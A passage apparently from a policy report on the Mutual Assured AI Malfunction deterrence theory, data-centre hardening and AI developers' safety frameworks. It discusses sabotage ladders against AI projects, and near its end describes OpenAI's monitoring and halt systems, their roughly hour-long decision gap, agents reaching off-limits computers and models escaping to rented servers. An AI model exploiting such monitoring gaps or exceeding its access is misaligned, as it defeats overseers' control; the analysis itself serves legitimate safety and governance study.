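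They argue that states will deter one another from using AI to seize dominance, because each can sabotage the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival

A state with the only superintelligence might use it to design weapons that disabled its opponents' nuclear forces, and could then dictate terms to them. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure those opponents. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the theory, that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

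They most fear an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement without any human help. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. A government that saw a rival starting a recursion would therefore have a strong reason to interfere, even at some risk of war.

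In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt suggest that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten an American project in the same way. They think Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. That may make Russia more dangerous, since it could still gain by stopping other countries from getting it.

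The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Spying is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI, are at the top. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival time to back down.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a longer list, which puts frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers between covert sabotage and missile strikes. If data centres became very hard to damage, an attacker might target people instead, although the killing of Iran's nuclear scientists suggests this is a poor way to stop a large programme.

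A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas a state practising MAIM would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded. The deterrent is mainly the prospect of spending a fortune on a project that a rival will wreck. It could work even if the victim never found out who was responsible.

The theory combines a forecast that states will sabotage dangerous projects, whether or not anyone recommends it, with advice that states keep their own projects open to sabotage, because the alternative is an unrestrained race. Someone could accept the forecast but reject the advice, for instance by concluding that America should fortify its data centres as fast as possible.

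### Keeping the threat stable

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to prepare for mutual sabotage before a crisis. They propose that states tell one another which projects they would regard as intolerable, agree on ways to verify what data centres are doing, and prepare cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles. Inspectors would have to be able to distinguish AI systems that are autonomously developing better AI from an ordinary chatbot service, or a state might attack the wrong data centre.

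*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger a city. The superpowers put many of their missile silos far from cities too. This advice is hard to reconcile with any plan to house researchers beside the machines, as in the Chinese zone in *AI 2027*. A data centre needs technicians on site, but the researchers can work from far away.

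In the revised version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call hardening data centres "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise". They object to both the cost and the strategy, but they do not call for leaving data centres unguarded. Hendrycks and Khoja more specifically oppose hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". Putting a gigawatt of chips inside a mountain would probably fit that description, while building a fence would not.

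The paper's precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defence. Each side reasoned that the other might be tempted to attack first if it could shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable, but such agreements can end, as this one did when the United States withdrew in 2002.

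The claims that hardening is impractical and that it is dangerous are in some tension, because states don't need to be warned against hardening if it can't protect a frontier data centre from a superpower. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres would be hard to bury, and that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would slow it down and make it much less competitive. The warning matters more if hardening becomes more practical, for example because states become willing to accept these drawbacks or because developers learn to train good models on much smaller sites.

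### The conflict with the defensive plans

If stability depends on each side being able to stop the other, a data centre that outsiders cannot disable undermines it. MAIM therefore conflicts with several plans for protecting AI companies, most directly with SL5, the RAND security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Hendrycks and colleagues write that security good enough to keep out a superpower would "heighten MAIM escalation risks".

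Strong security could make an attack on a data centre more likely. Spies who can see inside a company can report that it is not attempting a recursion, which may reassure their government. If SL5 kept them out, that government would have to guess. Good network security also blocks the mildest forms of sabotage, which leaves a frightened government with the violent ones. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's critical post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, defended the paper by arguing that even stealing a rival's weights makes an attack less necessary, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

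Delaney argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should oppose SL5 and build data centres far from military and civilian infrastructure, while anyone who prefers the race should harden data centres early and invest in training spread over many sites. A government that did some of each could end up with the disadvantages of both, because half-finished fortifications alarm a rival without stopping it.

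Much of the protection described so far is compatible with MAIM. Bodyguards, turnstiles, background checks and SL3 do little to stop a superpower from sabotaging a data centre, and blast walls that limit the damage from a stray drone would not stop a determined missile attack. MAIM does conflict with burial, missile defence, wide dispersal and SL5.

Motives are also hard to judge from outside. The UAE is considering underground data centres because of Iranian drones and missiles, and an American company might build its own power station because the local grid is full. In a satellite photograph, either project would look much like preparation for a bid for dominance.

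### How hardening could bring on an attack

A calculation with invented numbers makes the argument easier to test. Suppose a state strikes its rival's data centres if

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain dominance, s is the chance that a strike prevents this, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is the cost of the conflict that follows. Let q = 0.5, s = 0.6, L = 100 and C = 25. The left side comes to 30, which is more than 25, so the state strikes. If hardening cuts s to 0.3, the left side falls to 15 and the state holds back. Once finished, the hardening works.

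Construction takes years and is hard to hide, so the state has reason to strike before it is finished. During construction s is still 0.6, but the state can see that s will soon be 0.3. If it strikes now, its expected loss is 45, made up of 25 for the conflict and 20 for the chance that the rival gains dominance anyway. If it waits until the work is finished, striking will no longer be worthwhile and its expected loss will be 50.

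On these numbers the state would have struck an unprotected site too, so the hardening arguably changed nothing. It does make a difference if the state can wait for better information. Suppose the rival has an even chance of gaining dominance, and the state will know for certain in a year whether it will. The state's expected losses are then as follows.

| The state's choice | Data centres stay vulnerable | Hardening finishes within the year |
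|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 45 | 45 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 32.5 | 47.5 |

If the data centres stay vulnerable, waiting is clearly better. Half the time, the state learns that there is no danger and never strikes. The other half, it strikes with a 60% chance of success and loses 65 on average (25 for the conflict and 40 for the chance of failure), so the expected loss from waiting is 32.5. But if the hardening will be finished by then, a late strike would succeed only 30% of the time, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 47.5. Striking now becomes the better choice, so in this version the hardening causes an attack that might never have happened.

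With the other numbers unchanged, an early strike stops being worthwhile once the cost of conflict, C, rises above 30, and C could be far higher between two nuclear powers. In that case, hardening would protect the data centre without provoking an early strike. The argument also depends on the state getting good information in time, which many critics doubt.

Hardening may also change q. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. If the construction persuaded the state that q was 0.9, it would strike even after the work was finished, since 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 is 27.

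By the same formula, building data centres in remote places makes an attack more tempting, because fewer people would die and C would be lower. Supporters of MAIM partly want this, since a threat to kill a city's worth of people is hard to believe. But it may put the technicians at the site at greater risk.

### What a rival can see

In the first version of the example, where data centres are vulnerable, a state strikes if q is above about 0.42. It cannot know q, so a small error could start a war, for example if its intelligence agency reported 0.5 when the true value was 0.35. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) identifies uncertainty about the technology before AGI arrives as a source of such miscalculation.

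Jason Ross Arnold develops the point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't detect a better algorithm that way. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, although American agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. A state could also make the opposite mistake and interpret chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as a sign of an approaching breakthrough.

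Arnold also worries about pre-emptive attacks. If China expects America to attack as soon as America thinks China is close to superintelligence, China may attack first, and American planners could reason the same way. Both governments would have an incentive to hide their progress. Spying, which is supposed to reduce tensions, would also help the spies' own country catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence. In their view, MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that this is circular. He says a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it does not know when to carry out the threat.

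The problem may not be fully circular. Ordinary spying could justify a mild threat, which might lead to a limited inspection, and so on. But this would take years of diplomacy, and several people building AI expect AGI before then.

### Where the red line is

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the clearest thing to deter is the start of a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation of AI with full autonomy. But companies can approach full autonomy gradually. A state that tolerates AI doing half of the research is unlikely to start bombing when the share reaches 55%, or when it later reaches 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI for part of their research, yet no government is publicly known to have sabotaged either company in response.

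Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

The power grid is a helpful comparison, but it makes deterrence look easier than it is, because everyone would notice a national blackout. A company could pass the point at which its AI needed no human researchers without any obvious sign, and its own managers might disagree about whether it had happened.

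Timing is another problem. MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could finish before anyone outside had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even if they are right, a government would have to detect the recursion, agree on what it meant and climb several rungs of the escalation ladder in that time.

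MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Inspectors can find a chip factory or count the chips in a building more easily than they can judge how autonomous the software is. But states would have to give up much of the benefit of advanced AI, and today's largest data centres might already be over the line. MIRI, which wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether for now, considers this tradeoff worthwhile, but most governments currently do not.

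### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could be confident of success. The victim can rebuild, move training to another site, put chips underground or spread them over many places. Developers also make their software more efficient every year, so they need fewer chips to reach a given ability.

Destroying chips may set a country back less than one would expect. Suppose a country's computing power triples each year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves its suppliers and half-built data centres alone. If construction goes on as planned, a year later the country will have 70% of the computing power it would have had without the attack, which puts it about four months behind. Its government could also take over the surviving chips and give them to the leading company. If that company had a quarter of the country's chips and the attack destroyed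 half of every company's stock, it would end up with twice as many chips as it had before.

The effects of an attack on chip factories would last longer, because it would cut off future supply. But China also uses chips made in Taiwan, so it would harm itself by attacking the factories there. Such an attack would also leave chips already installed working.

Software sabotage also has limits. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and never halted them. He calls this a limited sample, and the players were presumably guessing about the effects.

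A defender of the paper replied to Wildeford and Delaney that states could threaten to attack any large underground data centre still under construction, and could agree to keep their compute centralised. The first proposal is the early strike from the worked example, presented as a way to keep the peace. It might succeed if the threat alone prevented construction. If construction went ahead, a government would have to choose between starting a war over an unfinished data centre and admitting that it had been bluffing.

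A few days after the paper came out, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They observed that a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. It may as well continue and hope that any sabotage fails. In the example, a strike fails 40% of the time, and a government that wanted superintelligence badly enough might accept those odds.

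Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful against such a state. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less alarming methods if it knew that a recursion would bring the harshest response. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, that sabotage slows dangerous projects down. They also say that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can verify one another's projects. Those years would be valuable if governments used them to make verification possible. MIRI argues that if sabotage cannot reliably stop a project, a state would have to threaten wider punishment instead, which is more likely to escalate.

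Delay becomes harder to sustain as the technology spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. Two superpowers might be able to watch each other's largest data centres, but they would struggle to watch every country or company that could afford a small one.

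### Escalation

A cyberattack on a data centre could escalate into a much worse conflict. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more dangerous because, as far as is publicly known, the Chinese missiles that can reach the continental United States carry nuclear warheads. An American president would have about half an hour to decide whether a missile was heading for a data centre or for Washington.

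Everyone involved also has to understand the scheme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a warning from nuclear strategy that there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word". A state that had never heard of MAIM, or did not believe in it, would see an attack on a data centre as ordinary aggression. The paper also suggests that a long period of deterrence could make AI more dangerous, since each state would want systems that strongly favoured it and kept its rivals in check, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power. But it accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war, which is Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to concerns about escalation.

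Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by six months or more, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25%. These figures are one person's guesses, but they show how a theory can seem plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

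Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and commits itself to massive retaliation against any sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The threat of retaliation would raise C in the example, and a government could announce it much faster than it could build a tunnel. But the threat would deter a rival only if the rival believed that the United States would risk nuclear war over a data centre.

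Some RAND researchers want to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two powers restrain themselves, reassure each other and become more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Their plan includes making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If that meant building data centres that could survive a Chinese attack, it would weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends. Stocking spare transformers and preparing hospitals to work without the cloud would be much less provocative, because these measures limit the harm from an attack without making a bid for dominance much easier.

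## Whether protecting AI developers counts as safety policy

Making sure a hospital can work without the cloud looks like safety policy because it protects patients. Stocking a cabin may also be sensible, but it doesn't look much like safety policy because it protects only the cabin's owner. The difference matters because AI companies ask for trust based on their safety work, and because some plans to protect them would need public money.

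A measure counts as safety policy if it meets four conditions:

1. It addresses a named hazard.
2. It gives somebody the job of acting and defines the trigger.
3. It exists in writing, and outsiders can check it.
4. It lowers the risk for people other than its authors.

A factory's fire plan easily passes the test for safety policy because wardens act when the alarm sounds, an inspector can read the plan on the wall, and everyone in the building benefits. A ladder outside the manager's own window fails the test, but that doesn't make it wrong, and the manager would still have good reason to keep it.

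| Measure | Named hazard | Who acts, and when | Written and checkable | Lowers risk for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's bunker | Governments that want AGI | OpenAI, before release | No | Hardly |
| Private land | AI going badly wrong | The owner, at will | No | No |
| Executive guards | Violent individuals | Guards, on a threat | Only the spending | A little |
| Government project | Theft, and a rival's lead | The state, trigger unclear | In outline | Disputed |
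| SL5 | Theft by leading states | The company, no fixed trigger | Yes, as a draft | Yes, if theft is dangerous |
| Hardened data centres | Attack or disaster | The owner, in advance | Partly | Depends on the work inside |

Guards hired to protect executives can also protect other people. The guards at OpenAI's headquarters protected everybody in the building from a man with kerosene, and a fire at Altman's house could have spread to neighbouring homes.

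SL5 comes closest to passing, because anyone can read and criticize the draft standard. Its weakness is that no outsider could order a company to start on the most expensive measures.

How much other people benefit from hardening a data centre depends on what it is used for. Banks and hospitals benefit from its survival if it runs their services, but if it is training a frontier model, outsiders benefit only if finishing that model would leave them better off.

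### What the frameworks and laws cover

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign state had quietly copied its model.

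The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is stricter about theft. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days. They also agree to restrict entry to data centres, inspect them for intruders and unauthorised devices, and check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased weights.

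OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both sets of rules. It covers hazards that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company encrypts its weights, can require several people to approve access, and keeps teams ready to contain incidents. The framework has one sentence on buildings, which covers access controls and inspections where the company hosts its models. It treats staff mainly as a possible source of theft, to be screened, trained and monitored. It has nothing on protecting staff from attack, on shelters, or on spreading machines over several sites.

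The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about who decides. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

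In December 2025, Anthropic published its framework for SB 53, which covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. A 2024 Anthropic policy had promised staff exercises for a pause in training and a theft of weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends levels of weight security based on what a model can do. Commitments to weight security are common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found weight security in 11 company policies and capability thresholds in nine.

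These rules mostly cover buildings as places where model weights are stored. A drone strike that destroyed a data centre without exposing any weights would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident in Europe, because both definitions concern harm involving a model. SB 53 does protect some staff, but as whistleblowers, by forbidding employers to retaliate against them.

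Ordinary employment law does more for the physical safety of AI developers' staff. Since July 2024, California has required most employers to keep a written plan against workplace violence, which must name the people responsible and explain how staff can report a threat. Employees and state inspectors can read it. The plan covers the office but not employees working from home, and the most serious attack of 2026 began at a house.

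### Whether the measures touch the hazard

Critics can fairly object that guarding the people who built a dangerous model does not change the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that OpenAI's agents reached off-limits computers in July 2026, so the danger may start inside the protected site, where keeping intruders out would not prevent it.

The best reply is that safety work in a crisis needs living staff and working machines. Somebody has to notice that a model is misbehaving, work out why, and test a fix, and much of this takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers. A company that lost the machines it uses for monitoring, or the few engineers who understood them, might keep running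 models that it could no longer monitor.

This is a good argument for protecting a short list of people and systems, including the engineers on call, the monitoring machines and a spare copy of the tools. It is a much weaker argument for protecting the chief executive or the largest training site. Chips need no care once their power is off, unlike a nuclear reactor, whose operators must be able to stay in the control room because it needs cooling long after shutdown. If the danger is a model in training, losing the site may even help. The argument is strongest for models already in public use, since a company may need both staff and machines to withdraw or repair them.

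### Whether a private exit encourages gambling

A developer with somewhere safe to go might accept a risk that would otherwise seem too high. A related problem in economics is moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

The evidence is mixed on whether protection encourages people to take risks. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that more car insurance led to more traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998. No-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, raised deaths by about 6%. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found in 2002 that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely across 61 countries, particularly where institutions were weak. But Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws in 2003 and found no significant sign that drivers who wore belts took more risks. After Oregon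 offered places in a public health insurance scheme by lottery in 2008, Katherine Baicker and colleagues found no significant change in smoking or obesity among those who gained cover.

One plausible reading of these studies is that protection encourages risk-taking mainly when the decision-maker keeps the gains and other people bear much of the loss. Banks and AI companies fit this description better than smokers do. But the studies concern losses that societies routinely absorb, such as car crashes, which are far smaller than a global catastrophe.

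Some invented numbers show how large the effect might be. Suppose a selfish developer values success at 1 and would lose 99 in a catastrophe. Going ahead is worthwhile if

(1 − r) × 1 > r × 99

where r is the chance of catastrophe, so the developer will accept any risk below 1%. A shelter that halved the personal loss would raise this limit to about 2%. A shelter that worked in only a tenth of catastrophes, and then saved half of what its owner valued, would cut the loss by 5% and raise the limit to about 1.05%. Making the prize ten times larger, with no shelter at all, would raise it to about 9%.

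A shelter's effect on a developer's willingness to build AGI depends on how well the developer believes the shelter works. Altman said in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong, so by his own account they should hardly affect his willingness to build it. Preparations might have more effect if the developer expected a disaster that a shelter could outlast. Even then, money and rivalry are probably much stronger incentives. Anthropic's market value reached about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

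A company could deal with the rest of the problem with little effort by asking the people who approve a frontier training run to tell the board about any private retreat, without giving its address. Directors already disclose shareholdings that might bias their decisions.

### Faith and advertising

Karen Hao, whose book is the source of the bunker story, has described belief in AGI as quasi-religious. She also reports that Sutskever asked colleagues what would happen if bad actors cut off his hand and used it on a palm scanner to reach the company's secrets, according to Australian Book Review's *AI will kill us/save us* (2025).

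Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a different criticism in *The AI Con* (2025). They see people who predict doom and people who predict paradise as alike, because both present the technology as immensely powerful and its arrival as inevitable. On this view, talk of a bunker promotes the product by implying that a company must be making something extraordinary if it needs to hide its scientists from the world's governments. It also draws attention away from harms that AI already does, for example to workers.

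Sincere faith and salesmanship are different explanations, although both can exist in one company. Advertising is a poor explanation for the bunker remark, since Sutskever made it to a small group of colleagues and the public heard about it two years later from a journalist. The remark could still have motivated those colleagues. Telling new researchers that they will need a bunker also tells them that they have joined the most important project in the world, which can encourage them to work longer hours.

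Neither explanation shows that the danger is unreal. Thieves want model weights whether or not the owners believe AI could end the world. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights, as OpenAI's framework allows, would protect even against the severed hand, because one person's hand would not be enough. It has also become harder to defend the idea that the danger is mostly marketing, because OpenAI has accepted expensive delays. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

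The criticism does identify a useful warning sign. A plan that mostly expresses a feeling, with no budget or conditions for putting it into effect, may improve its writers' morale more than anyone's safety.

### Protection as an excuse to race

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic replied that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and show that careful development can succeed commercially.

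Critics of this approach fear that developers will treat each new safeguard as a reason to go faster. In a similar case in August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough to prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may have been right, but it was still using a protective measure as a reason to continue. A company with excellent security could similarly argue that it is the safest place to build superintelligence and should therefore build it first.

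The reply is that a company cannot safely slow down if others can steal its model weights. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of a reckless rival and wants to spend six of them on testing. If its weights are secure, it can finish the tests and still be six months ahead. If the rival steals the weights on the first day of testing, the lead is gone and the rival can continue development while the company tests, so even a cautious company has a reason not to pause.

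I find no flaw in that reasoning as far as it goes.

However, this reasoning applies only to protecting model weights, not to bodyguards or remote land. It also shows only that security makes slowing down possible. The company might instead use all 12 months of its lead to get further ahead.

Protecting AI developers' lead would improve safety if they promised to use the extra time to make AI safer. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its firmest promise to pause. OpenAI has stopped some work, and Constantin reports that it described its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman have since written that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Outsiders cannot yet hold them to this, but it is the kind of commitment that would make a secure lead safer.

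### Secrecy and outside checks

Security measures that protect an AI developer can also hide its safety problems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A company working under military secrecy might not have been allowed to disclose the incidents, and its staff could have risked prosecution for doing so.

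Defenders of secrecy can reply that outsiders need to know whether security measures work, and that this does not require publishing their design. There is a precedent at American nuclear plants, where a mock attack force tests each plant's guards at least once every three years. The regulator sees everything and reports the overall results to Congress, but the details are kept from the public. SB 53 contains a weaker version of this. A company may black out parts of its published framework for security reasons, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

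The reply succeeds only if someone independent has the right to inspect what the company keeps secret. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, which leaves the choice with the company. An inspector with a security clearance, a right of entry and permission to publish a verdict would answer most of the criticism. Without one, the public has to take the company's word that it is keeping only its security measures secret.

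### Plans aimed at the public

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called for AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). Trial and error guarantees occasional failures, and Robinson thinks they grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

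Robinson was talking about how companies work day to day, as well as what the law requires. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and thought its culture was broken. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

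Safety planning in the nuclear comparison also covers people who live near the plant. American regulators require emergency plans for an area of about ten miles around a nuclear plant, where people might breathe in radioactive material, and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. Operators and local authorities rehearse the plans every two years. Many states offer nearby residents potassium iodide, which Altman also had in his private stockpile. Unlike his stockpile, the public scheme has a named hazard, a trigger for action and a list of people to help who did not build the plant.

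Governments can plan for AI emergencies, but they cannot limit those plans to the area around a site, because a model can do harm wherever there is a network connection. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three cases: a model escaping human control, a foreign theft of weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It also recommended ways to close the gaps it found. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the federal playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents each year, which should give planners better evidence than hypothetical scenarios.

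Companies can also plan to stop their own AI systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has gone online, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

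Deciding to halt a model may take much longer than halting it. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and otherwise were expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, a model could keep going for about an hour before the 35-second halt began. It could run thousands of commands in that time, so the automatic stop is the more reassuring feature.

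Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails, whereas most plans to protect compute try to keep the machines running through an attack. This gives a saboteur an easy way to interrupt OpenAI's research. People outside the company are probably still better off, since an interrupted experiment does them little harm and an unsupervised one could do them a great deal.

These procedures do well on the test because they name a hazard, define triggers and responsible teams, and exist in writing. They are weak on outside checking, because OpenAI sets the rules and can change them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of a certain kind continues. It compared this ideal with the evidence that aviation and nuclear power demand, but called it an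 aspiration.

Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research machines. If somebody stole a model, or a copy escaped and ran on rented servers abroad, stopping it would require help from cloud companies and several governments. These companies and governments would need to know beforehand whom to call, what evidence would justify cutting off a customer, and who had the authority to order it.
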